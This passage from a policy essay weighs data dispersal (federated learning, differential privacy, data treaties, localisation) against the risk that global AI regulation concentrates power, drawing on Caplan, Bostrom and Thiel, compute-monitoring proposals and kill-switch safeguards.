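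Separate custody also gives more people the chance to refuse an illegal demand, but this protection disappears if a president can replace them all.

### Training a model without moving the records

Researchers often want to find a pattern across many people without needing to know who they are. Suppose five hospitals want an AI model that recognises a rare lung disease on scans, and none has enough patients to train a good one. *Federated learning* lets them train it together while the scans stay where they are:

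1. A coordinator, perhaps a university, sends every hospital the same starting model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own scans, which slightly changes the model's parameters.
3. Each hospital sends the changed parameters back.
4. The coordinator averages them, giving more weight to hospitals with more scans. If a hospital with 8,000 scans moves a parameter to 0.56 and one with 2,000 moves it to 0.46, their average is 0.54.
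5. The coordinator sends out the averaged model, and the hospitals repeat the process until it stops improving.

During the pandemic, 20 hospitals around the world used this method to predict how much oxygen Covid patients would need. On the main measure of accuracy, their joint model did 16% better on average than models that hospitals had trained alone.

The changed parameters can still leak information. If a hospital trains on only a few scans at a time, an attacker may be able to partly reconstruct the scans from the changes. Hospitals can hide their individual contributions with random numbers that cancel out. Suppose hospital A's figure is 40 and hospital B's is 25, and they secretly agree on the random number 712. A adds it and sends 752, while B subtracts it and sends −687. The coordinator adds the two and gets the correct total, 65, without learning either hospital's figure.

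The finished model can also leak personal data. Models are often more confident about examples they trained on, so someone who has a patient's scan may be able to tell whether it was in the training data. If all the training scans came from an HIV clinic, this would reveal the patient's diagnosis.

*Differential privacy* limits such leaks by adding random noise during training. Including or leaving out one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.72 and the number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient was included. After studying the model, the attacker can be at most 52.5% sure if ε is 0.1, 73% if it is 1, and 99.3% if it is 5. A smaller ε protects patients better, but the extra noise makes the model less accurate, especially for rare diseases and small minorities.

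Federated learning also doesn't settle who controls the resulting model. The coordinator normally has a copy and could sell it or use it for something else, unless a contract or law prevents this. The hospitals have copies too, so any of them could leak it.

Federated learning, which trains a model on separate databases without collecting their records, can keep data dispersed while giving one organisation much of the power that concentrated data would have brought. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to prevent repression. A police force could train a model this way on the records of ten phone companies, then have each company run it and report the customers it identified as protest organisers.

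### A treaty on personal data

The Council of Europe opened a data protection treaty, Convention 108, for signature in 1981 and has since written an updated version, Convention 108+. States outside Europe can join. The updated text, *Convention 108 Plus* (2018), reproduced on Mehmet Bedii Kaya's website, requires parties to apply purpose limitation, avoid excessive collection and keep identifiable data only as long as necessary. Their regulators must neither seek nor accept instructions. A regulator that receives information from a foreign counterpart may use it only for the purposes in the request.

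Convention 108+ covers defence and national security, unlike the Council of Europe's AI convention. A party can make exceptions to purpose limitation for these reasons, but only if they are set out in law and are necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. It can also exempt its intelligence agencies from some of the regulator's powers, provided that someone else reviews them independently. The agencies' use of data must still be lawful and proportionate.

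The update needs 38 ratifications to enter into force. Moldova became the 34th state to ratify it on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The Council's lists for September, October and November show no further ratifications of it, so the update is almost certainly not in force yet. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified the AI convention on 28 October, according to the Council's list for that month.

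Neither the United States nor China has joined even the original convention. Russia ratified it in 2013, but the Moscow police later used the Sfera system against protesters. Such a treaty can help a regulator in a country whose government accepts legal limits, but it can't create the independent courts needed to make those limits effective.

### Free flow, with conditions

Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, proposed "data free flow with trust" in 2019. The OECD's *Fostering cross border data flows with trust* explains that data should be able to cross borders but still receive the desired oversight and protection when it arrives. To pursue this, the OECD's members, mostly rich democracies, adopted principles in 2022 on government access to data that companies hold. The principles include legal limits, oversight and a way for people to seek redress, but they aren't binding. In March 2026,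 66 members of the World Trade Organization also launched an e-commerce agreement with a provision on data protection, according to *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Giardini, 2026).

Even allies find it hard to trust each other with personal data. In 2015 and 2020, the EU's highest court struck down arrangements for sending such data to the United States, largely because of American surveillance. A lower EU court upheld the current arrangement in 2025, but Freshfields' *Rising risks and shifting rules for international data transfers* describes that decision as a temporary confirmation. Simmons & Simmons' *Data Protection Update* (2026) warns that a US Supreme Court ruling on the removal of Federal Trade Commission members now threatens the arrangement. The commission enforces companies' promises under the arrangement, so its independence from the president matters to Europeans.

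The United States also limits data leaving the country. A Justice Department rule took full effect on 6 October 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *Roundup of cross border data transfer developments*. It restricts or prohibits access to bulk sensitive data on Americans by people and companies linked to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. For example, it covers the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices or the health data of more than 10,000 people, even if the seller has removed people's names.

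This makes it harder for Beijing to buy files on American judges and officers, but it doesn't stop Washington from buying them. Patel (2026) warns in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans.

### China's proposals and the United Nations

The World Data Organization held its first general meeting in Beijing on 30 March 2026. It aims to promote data development and secure data exchange, according to Xinhua's *World Data Organization established in Beijing* (2026). It is formally non-governmental and has 200 members from more than 40 countries, according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Ambassador Kah Featured at the World Data Organization*. ECNS's *World Data Organization launches in Beijing to boost data governance* (2026) reports that China wants each country to have a right to data development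 and to choose a governance model suited to its conditions.

China also favours binding rules. At the UN Human Rights Council in March, it and Ecuador called for a new global treaty, while European states pointed to existing laws such as the GDPR, according to MacPhail (2026). But a treaty could restrict foreign companies and spies while leaving a government free to watch its own people. China's 2020 Global Initiative on Data Security, for example, opposes mass surveillance of other states but not mass surveillance at home.

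The UN adopted guidelines on computerised personal files in 1990, but notes that they don't legally bind states. Its special rapporteur on privacy, Ana Brian Nougrères, sees another gap. As MacPhail explains, international law covers transfers of data between states but not its direct collection from abroad, such as when a phone app sends a Kenyan's location straight to a server in California. In August 2026 Nougrères urged states to help negotiate binding rules on transfers, and companies to send as little data as possible, according to the Emirati news agency WAM.

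A UN working group is also trying to agree on recommendations for data governance. Its members are 27 states, including the United States and China, and 27 representatives from business, universities, civil society and the technical community. They are discussing common principles, compatibility between data systems, sharing the benefits of data and making cross-border flows safe. At the first meeting, in May 2025, the United States said that data governance belonged at the national level and that the group should only share information and build capacity, according to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*.

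The group's original timetable ended with a sixth meeting in April 2026. UNCTAD's *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* lists another meeting on 4–5 November to continue preparing the report for the General Assembly. The report's recommendations will not be binding.

### Keeping data at home

*Data localisation* is a requirement to keep data in the country. In the CBS News interview, Harari worried about files in Beijing or Washington, and also asked what would happen to gay people in Iran or Russia if the police knew about their sexuality. Localisation can make foreign access harder, which might help with the first danger, but it can also make access easier for the country's own police, which might make the second worse.

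In 2018 Apple transferred Chinese users' iCloud accounts to a data centre run with a state-owned company, to comply with Chinese law, and began storing the encryption keys in China. Chinese authorities had previously needed to go through the American legal system to get the keys, but after the move they could go through China's.

Localisation isn't a complete defence against foreign governments either. American law can require an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the server is in Paris. Foreign spies can also break into local systems. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Some of the files described debts, drug use and mental health. The records were in the United States and under American control, but keeping so many together made them an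 exceptionally valuable target.

The best place for data therefore depends on whom its owner has reason to fear. A French judge worried about the US government might want French servers run by a French company. A Russian dissident would be safer with a foreign provider that refuses the Russian government's demands. Encryption could help both if each alone holds the keys to their own data, because the server's location would then matter much less.

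### What dispersal costs

Harari accepted in 2018 that centralising medical data could produce better algorithms. Early in 2021 Israel gave Pfizer health data without names in return for priority access to its vaccine. Israel's largest health insurer had records on more than half the population, and its researchers soon compared almost 600,000 vaccinated people with similar people who weren't vaccinated. They found the vaccine prevented 94% of symptomatic cases. Researchers with incompatible records from hundreds of clinics would have taken longer, and more people might have died in the meantime.

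Some of these benefits are possible without making another copy of everybody's records. In England, the OpenSAFELY project lets researchers send their programs to the companies that store family doctors' records, and returns only summary results. In 2020 it analysed 17 million people's records within weeks. But this was possible partly because a few companies already held so many records.

Fraud detection is sometimes just as easy with separate databases. A pension office doesn't need a copy of the whole death register to ask the registry whether a particular pensioner has died. Organised fraud is harder to find this way. Ten benefit claims from ten cities may all look honest until somebody notices that the money goes to the same bank account. Honest people also have to prove the same facts repeatedly when systems are separate, and some who qualify for help will give up applying.

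Dispersal also makes oversight harder, as Sania and colleagues found when responsibility for a fragmented system was spread among many people. A regulator that can audit 100 systems a year could check ten national databases every year, but would need 60 years to check 6,000 local ones. Small organisations may also be less able to afford good security. Dispersal is therefore most worthwhile for records that would be especially dangerous if combined, and least worthwhile where it only creates thousands of badly protected copies.

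### If a government ignores the law

These measures differ greatly in how well they would hold up against a government that no longer obeyed its courts:

| Measure | Would it still work? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Not collecting data, or deleting every copy | Yes, for past records | A ruler can start collecting new ones |
| Encryption with keys that only users hold | Often | Police can hack phones or force people to unlock them |
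| Storage abroad | While the company and its government refuse demands | The company may give in to protect its local staff or sales |
| Separate custody | Perhaps for a while | The ruler can threaten or replace the custodians |
| Federated learning | Very little | Police can seize the original records |
| Purpose limitation, regulators and search logs | No | They need courts and officials who enforce the rules |
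| International agreements | Very little | Other states can stop sending data but can't protect what is already there |

A government can also weaken the technical measures while its courts still function. According to press reports, Britain secretly ordered Apple in early 2025 to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users.

A democracy has to keep some dangerous records, because it can't collect taxes or treat patients without them. To prevent their misuse, it must rely mainly on law and on having separate institutions hold them. But it doesn't need to keep years of data on everyone's movements or the keys to their private messages. Legislators can have these deleted, or forbid their collection, while they still have the power to do so.

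## Could global regulation itself create a dangerous concentration of power?

People whose government misuses their records can sometimes flee to another country, and foreign newspapers can report what domestic ones are not allowed to. Critics of global regulation fear it would create an authority that nobody could escape. If they are right, Harari's two claims conflict, because global regulation, the remedy for weak national rules, could produce the concentration of power he warns about.

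### A world without outsiders

The economist Bryan Caplan makes the most careful version of this objection in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He asks why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, which tried to control almost every part of life, didn't last. He argues that Soviet and Chinese totalitarianism ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it. He doesn't think poor performance brought the regimes down, since Stalin and Mao were secure while millions of their people starved. Caplan thinks the new leaders had lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

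A regime can hide the outside world from its future leaders, as North Korea does. But then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its rivals can remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world government could stagnate without that danger, because it would have no rival to overtake it and no freer neighbour to make it look bad.

Caplan, unlike Harari, also doubts that better surveillance would make such regimes last longer. He argues that a government can keep a nation afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and that cameras don't reveal a secret sceptic rising through the ruling party. He worries more about brain scans, genetic screening and drugs that extend a dictator's life. AI may have weakened his point about secret sceptics, because a model that had read an official's messages for 20 years might detect doubts that colleagues had missed.

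Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 years, though he admitted that his figures involved guesswork. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and 25% if it fell to one. The 5% doesn't fit well with his statement in the same chapter that world government seemed likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than 50%, the 25% estimate implies an overall risk above 12.5%.

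The gap between 0.1% and 25% is more useful than either figure, because it shows how much of the danger Caplan attributes to the loss of independent countries. An AI treaty wouldn't abolish any countries, but he thinks cooperation could gradually lead to that. In his environmental example, states tire of negotiating one problem at a time, sign a general treaty, press the holdouts to join and create an agency to run it. Since environmental policy affects so much of the economy, the agency ends up running much of its members' domestic policy. As more work comes to depend on AI, an AI agency could grow in the same way. But states can sometimes reverse the process. In 2020 Britain left the European Union, which Caplan thought was perhaps halfway to a regional government.

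The legal scholar Ilya Somin adds, in an article for the Cato Institute, that people harmed by a world government couldn't "vote with their feet". This is a serious loss for citizens, but a global rule on AI is meant to take that option away from developers, who could avoid a national rule by moving to a country with laxer ones.

### Fear as a route to power

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, has an explanation for why people might accept such a government. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2024), he discussed two stories from the early 1900s in which the Antichrist, the final tyrant of Christian prophecy, takes over the world. Neither story makes clear why everybody submits. Thiel suggested that a modern Antichrist would talk about Armageddon all the time, because people who were frightened enough of nuclear war, pandemics or AI might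 accept a surveillance state they would otherwise reject. No outside power could check that state, and to stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI, it would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".

Thiel is right that frightened people accept powers they would normally refuse, though this is just as true of national governments. He goes too far when he argues that because nobody worries about a world state, people should worry about it more than about Armageddon. Neglect may justify studying a danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger is likely. His advice on treaties is better: countries should send negotiators who deeply doubt the benefits and will hold out for good terms, though he doesn't want to end globalisation.

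Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. The resemblance justifies checking Thiel's argument but not dismissing it. Lichtenberg also says that *The Pope and the Antichrist*, an essay Thiel and Sam Wolfe published in First Things in July 2026, attacks AI and climate regulators. But the essay is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI, and mentions AI only as one of several dangers that young people fear. The 2024 interview is a much better guide to what Thiel thinks about regulation.

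Kratsios made a shorter version of the argument in his New Delhi speech. He said that "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" become excuses for centralisation and increase "the danger that these tools will be used for tyrannical control". He didn't explain how a regulator would become tyrannical. The one international forum he named, the UN's Global Dialogue, has no authority to give orders.

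### When might surveillance be the lesser evil?

In the interview, Thiel was arguing against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis Nielsen (2023) calls important. Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity hasn't drawn a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly perish unless governments become far better at stopping dangerous individuals and cooperating with each other.

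Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide, and the threat of prison wouldn't deter them all. For a 90% chance that none of them succeeded, the police's chance of missing any given one would have to be no more than about one in 76,000.

Policing that reliable might require near-total surveillance. Bostrom imagines everybody wearing a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, governments could watch the whole world for less than 1% of its economic output.

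Bostrom presents the hypothesis as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, but he doesn't recommend building the system. He weighs it against other considerations, including the danger that a world government comes under a harmful ideology and never allows an alternative. Caplan concedes that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. The two disagree more about the probabilities than about the logic.

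For example, suppose a technology has a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, and worldwide surveillance would reduce this to 1% but bring a 5% chance of permanent totalitarianism. Surveillance is then worthwhile if totalitarianism would be less than 1.8 times as bad as destruction. If the technology had only a 2% chance of destroying civilisation and surveillance reduced it to 0.2%, totalitarianism would have to be less than 0.36 times as bad. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If so, surveillance would clearly not be worthwhile in the second case and might not be in the first.

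The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance (Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*). Surveillance might also create some of the attackers it is meant to catch. If resentment of the tags doubled the number of would-be attackers to 16,000, the police would have to halve their failure rate to keep everyone as safe as before.

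Governments couldn't build a reliable surveillance system in the days after somebody published instructions for causing mass destruction, so Bostrom considers building one in advance and keeping it on standby. But a dictator who later came to power would inherit it, much as the German occupiers inherited the Dutch population register.

Bostrom's hypothesis also covers technologies that only powerful states can use, which are dangerous because those states have incentives to attack or race each other. He thinks watching ordinary citizens would help much less here, and that governments would need a reliable way to make and keep agreements. The race to build the most capable AI is a problem of this kind as long as only a few states and companies can take part.

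### Watching machines or watching people

A global AI regulator would have to know more if more people could build something dangerous. As long as doing so takes thousands of specialised chips, the regulator can mostly monitor machines. According to Ansari, cloud companies already record details such as chip type, hours of use, power draw and network traffic for billing and other commercial purposes. Under one proposal, these companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and trigger a warning when the total reached some fraction of a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code.

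Training a model with 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours on H100s, so a company might set its warning at 3.5 million. A student who rents one chip for a month uses about 720 chip-hours, which the regulator would never notice. Inspectors would also have relatively few places to visit. According to GDN Online, a UN expert panel found that the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%.

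The regulator would still need to know who owns each large data centre, and cloud companies might have to check the identities of the owners and key staff of any customer that rents a lot of computing power, as banks do with account holders. But the regulator wouldn't need to know anything about the general public, so a would-be dictator who stole its files would learn nothing about a judge's debts or medical history.

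This changes as dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build or run:

| What a dangerous system needs | What a regulator would have to watch | What it would learn about people |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of specialised chips | A few hundred large data centres | Who owns them and who rents large parts of them |
| A few hundred chips | Thousands of smaller sites and cloud accounts | Which companies, universities and researchers use a lot of computing power |
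| A few chips | Chip sales, small cloud accounts and perhaps downloads | What a large number of individuals buy, rent and download |
| An ordinary home computer | Private computers | Potentially everything their owners type |

The writer Robert Wright, whom Caplan quotes, defended searches at the strictest end of this scale. He asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, which an international inspector might search for anthrax, or over their lives. Wright expected inspectors to search only where evidence had cast suspicion on someone. Inspectors looking for AI on home computers might have no such evidence until they had searched.

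If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, then in a little over seven years a single H100 running for 100 days could train a model as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP today. The range estimated by Ho and colleagues gives about 5 to 14 years. Progress may slow long before then, and nobody knows whether a model of that size would be dangerous. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so if a developer published the weights of a dangerous model, a regulator that wanted to stop people using it would have to start monitoring small users immediately.

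This is a good argument for acting early. A limit on large training runs, or on publishing dangerous weights, could make it unnecessary to police home computers later. But a delay helps only if people use it to prepare, for example by repairing software and stockpiling vaccines. Otherwise people will eventually be able to run dangerous AI on home computers anyway, and early regulation could become the first stage of the process Caplan fears, because governments will already have an agency they can assign to watch everyone.

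Even a treaty on chips can involve monitoring people. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes monitoring of researchers, which would affect far fewer people than searching home computers but would require an international body to keep files on individuals who hadn't broken any rule.

### A treaty, an inspectorate or a global AI project

Critics and supporters of "global governance" often use the term for arrangements that would concentrate very different amounts of power. A treaty can require each state to regulate its own developers without creating a central office, and every country keeps its own courts, police and army. States can check each other's compliance with their own intelligence agencies, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under several arms treaties.

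An inspectorate can collect information and accuse a state of cheating, but it may be unable to punish one. A powerful state using the inspectorate for its own ends is a more realistic danger than the inspectorate ruling the world. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the head of the organisation that inspects chemical weapons stocks.

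A single global AI project would hold the most capable systems. If a treaty also banned everyone else from building comparable ones, whoever controlled the project would have no competitor. Somebody planning the kind of AI-enabled coup that Davidson and his colleagues describe would need to take over only one organisation. Several governments could share control of the project, but everybody's safety would depend on that arrangement lasting.

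Caplan's objection is much stronger against such a project than against a treaty or an inspectorate. Under a treaty on large training runs, a dictatorship would still have freer neighbours. Its officials could read those countries' newspapers, and its citizens could still try to leave. The objection becomes stronger if the inspectorate can also switch off chips, because a country that depends on AI for its hospitals and power grid might have to obey the inspectorate on unrelated matters.

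### Does inaction leave power dispersed?

Power over AI is already concentrated without a global regulator. At the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, Guterres said that power once shifted among countries but was now moving from states "to a small number of companies and persons", according to dpa-AFX. He thought it extremely dangerous that only two countries and a limited number of companies could turn AI into a weapon. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, replied that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein this in. In July Guterres had said that most countries "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures" (L'Orient Today).

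As head of the UN, Guterres has an institutional interest in stronger global bodies, and Thiel has a financial interest in weaker ones. But the panel's figures on supercomputers support Guterres's point about countries. According to Fortune (2026), an article in the Catholic press turned Thiel's argument against him by accusing him of wanting an elite "superplutocracy" in place of democracy. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) told people who stressed the risks of government that "there are also risks of anarchy".

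The worst outcome of inaction would be for one state or company to get so far ahead in AI that nobody could resist it. Bostrom suggested in a 2006 paper that a technological breakthrough might let one nation or bloc subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied in a footnote that modern communications made it highly implausible that anyone could keep a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. The evidence so far supports Caplan. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, and Chinese developers have published the weights of capable models. But a seven-month lead could become decisive if AI takes over most of the work of improving AI. A world dictatorship could then arise without a treaty, and it too would have no outsiders to undermine it.

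If several states and companies stay close in capability instead, power will be in few hands, but its holders can check each other. A regulator could improve this situation by forcing the leaders to disclose what they are doing, or worsen it by freezing the present ranking. For example, a worldwide cap on training might leave American and Chinese companies with the best models and bar Brazil or India from catching up. Kratsios's complaint about protecting established companies would then apply to countries too.

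### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is a narrow mandate. A treaty could let the regulator measure large training runs but bar it from examining what people write, read or ask their chatbots. The treaty could also require every member's parliament to approve any extension of the regulator's powers. This would prevent the regulator from expanding its own powers, but one slow parliament could delay a lower training limit for years while more efficient training methods made the old limit useless.

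Inspectors can also learn whether a state is complying without learning its secrets. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on devices that would measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show only a green or red light. The owner had to trust that the device wasn't leaking a weapon design, and the inspector had to trust that the owner hadn't rigged it to show green. AI chips would present the same problem. Ansari describes a proposed "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case that would monitor everything going in and out of a chip. Its designers recommend building on open-source designs, which would let rival states look for hidden flaws, though each state would still have to check that the factory had followed the design.

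A device that counts operations is much less dangerous than one that controls them. Another design in Ansari's survey gives each chip a usage allowance that shrinks as it works. If the chip stops when the allowance runs out, whoever issues new allowances can shut down a country's AI by not renewing them. That would be very good for enforcement, but it would also create the kill switch Harari warned about. A treaty could limit the device to counting and leave any punishment to the member states, but then a state that cheated could keep training while the others argued about how to respond.

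Control of a kill switch could be split between rivals. Suppose each government has a 10% chance of supporting an abusive order and a 90% chance of supporting a justified one, and they decide independently:

| Who must agree | Chance that an abusive order passes | Chance that a justified order passes |
|---|---|---|
| One government | 10% | 90% |
| Both of two | 1% | 81% |
| All of five | 0.001% | 59% |
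| Any three of five | 0.9% | 99% |

Requiring unanimity protects best against abuse but blocks many justified orders. Requiring any three of five governments to agree protects better against abuse, and blocks fewer justified orders, than relying on one government or requiring two to agree. But it would let other countries outvote the United States and China, which neither seems likely to accept. The governments' decisions might also not be independent. The United States and China are rivals, but both might want to keep other countries behind, so a switch that needed only their two keys would offer little protection to a country like Brazil.

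Courts could review the regulator's orders. In 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected al-Qaeda supporters, and governments froze his money. He had no proper way to challenge the evidence. In 2008 the EU's highest court, which is independent of the UN, annulled the EU law that applied the sanctions to him. The ruling put pressure on the Security Council to make the process fairer, and the following year it created an ombudsperson for such cases. But if every national court could suspend an AI regulator's orders, a developer would look for the most sympathetic court. A treaty could make urgent orders take effect immediately and let judges review them within two weeks, though this would allow some wrongful shutdowns in the meantime.

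An expiry date forces governments to decide whether they still want the regulator. Finke points out that developers who expect a treaty to lapse can spend its last months preparing to expand, and that everyone with a stake in AI will know when to lobby. Governments may also renew emergency powers out of habit. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than 45 years later.

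States may also want a right to leave, which would give countries something like the exit that Somin wants for individuals. The treaty has to state this right explicitly. Finke explains that under the general law of treaties, a state usually can't withdraw from an agreement that doesn't mention withdrawal, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Finke recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 agreements in a study he cites.

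A right to leave global regulation protects governments more than citizens. A dictator could use it to escape inspection, while people abused by their own member state would have to wait for their government to change. The right is also of little use to a country that has handed over its chips or lost all its best researchers to a global project. Members could realistically leave only if each had enough chips and expertise to manage alone, but a government with those could also cheat.
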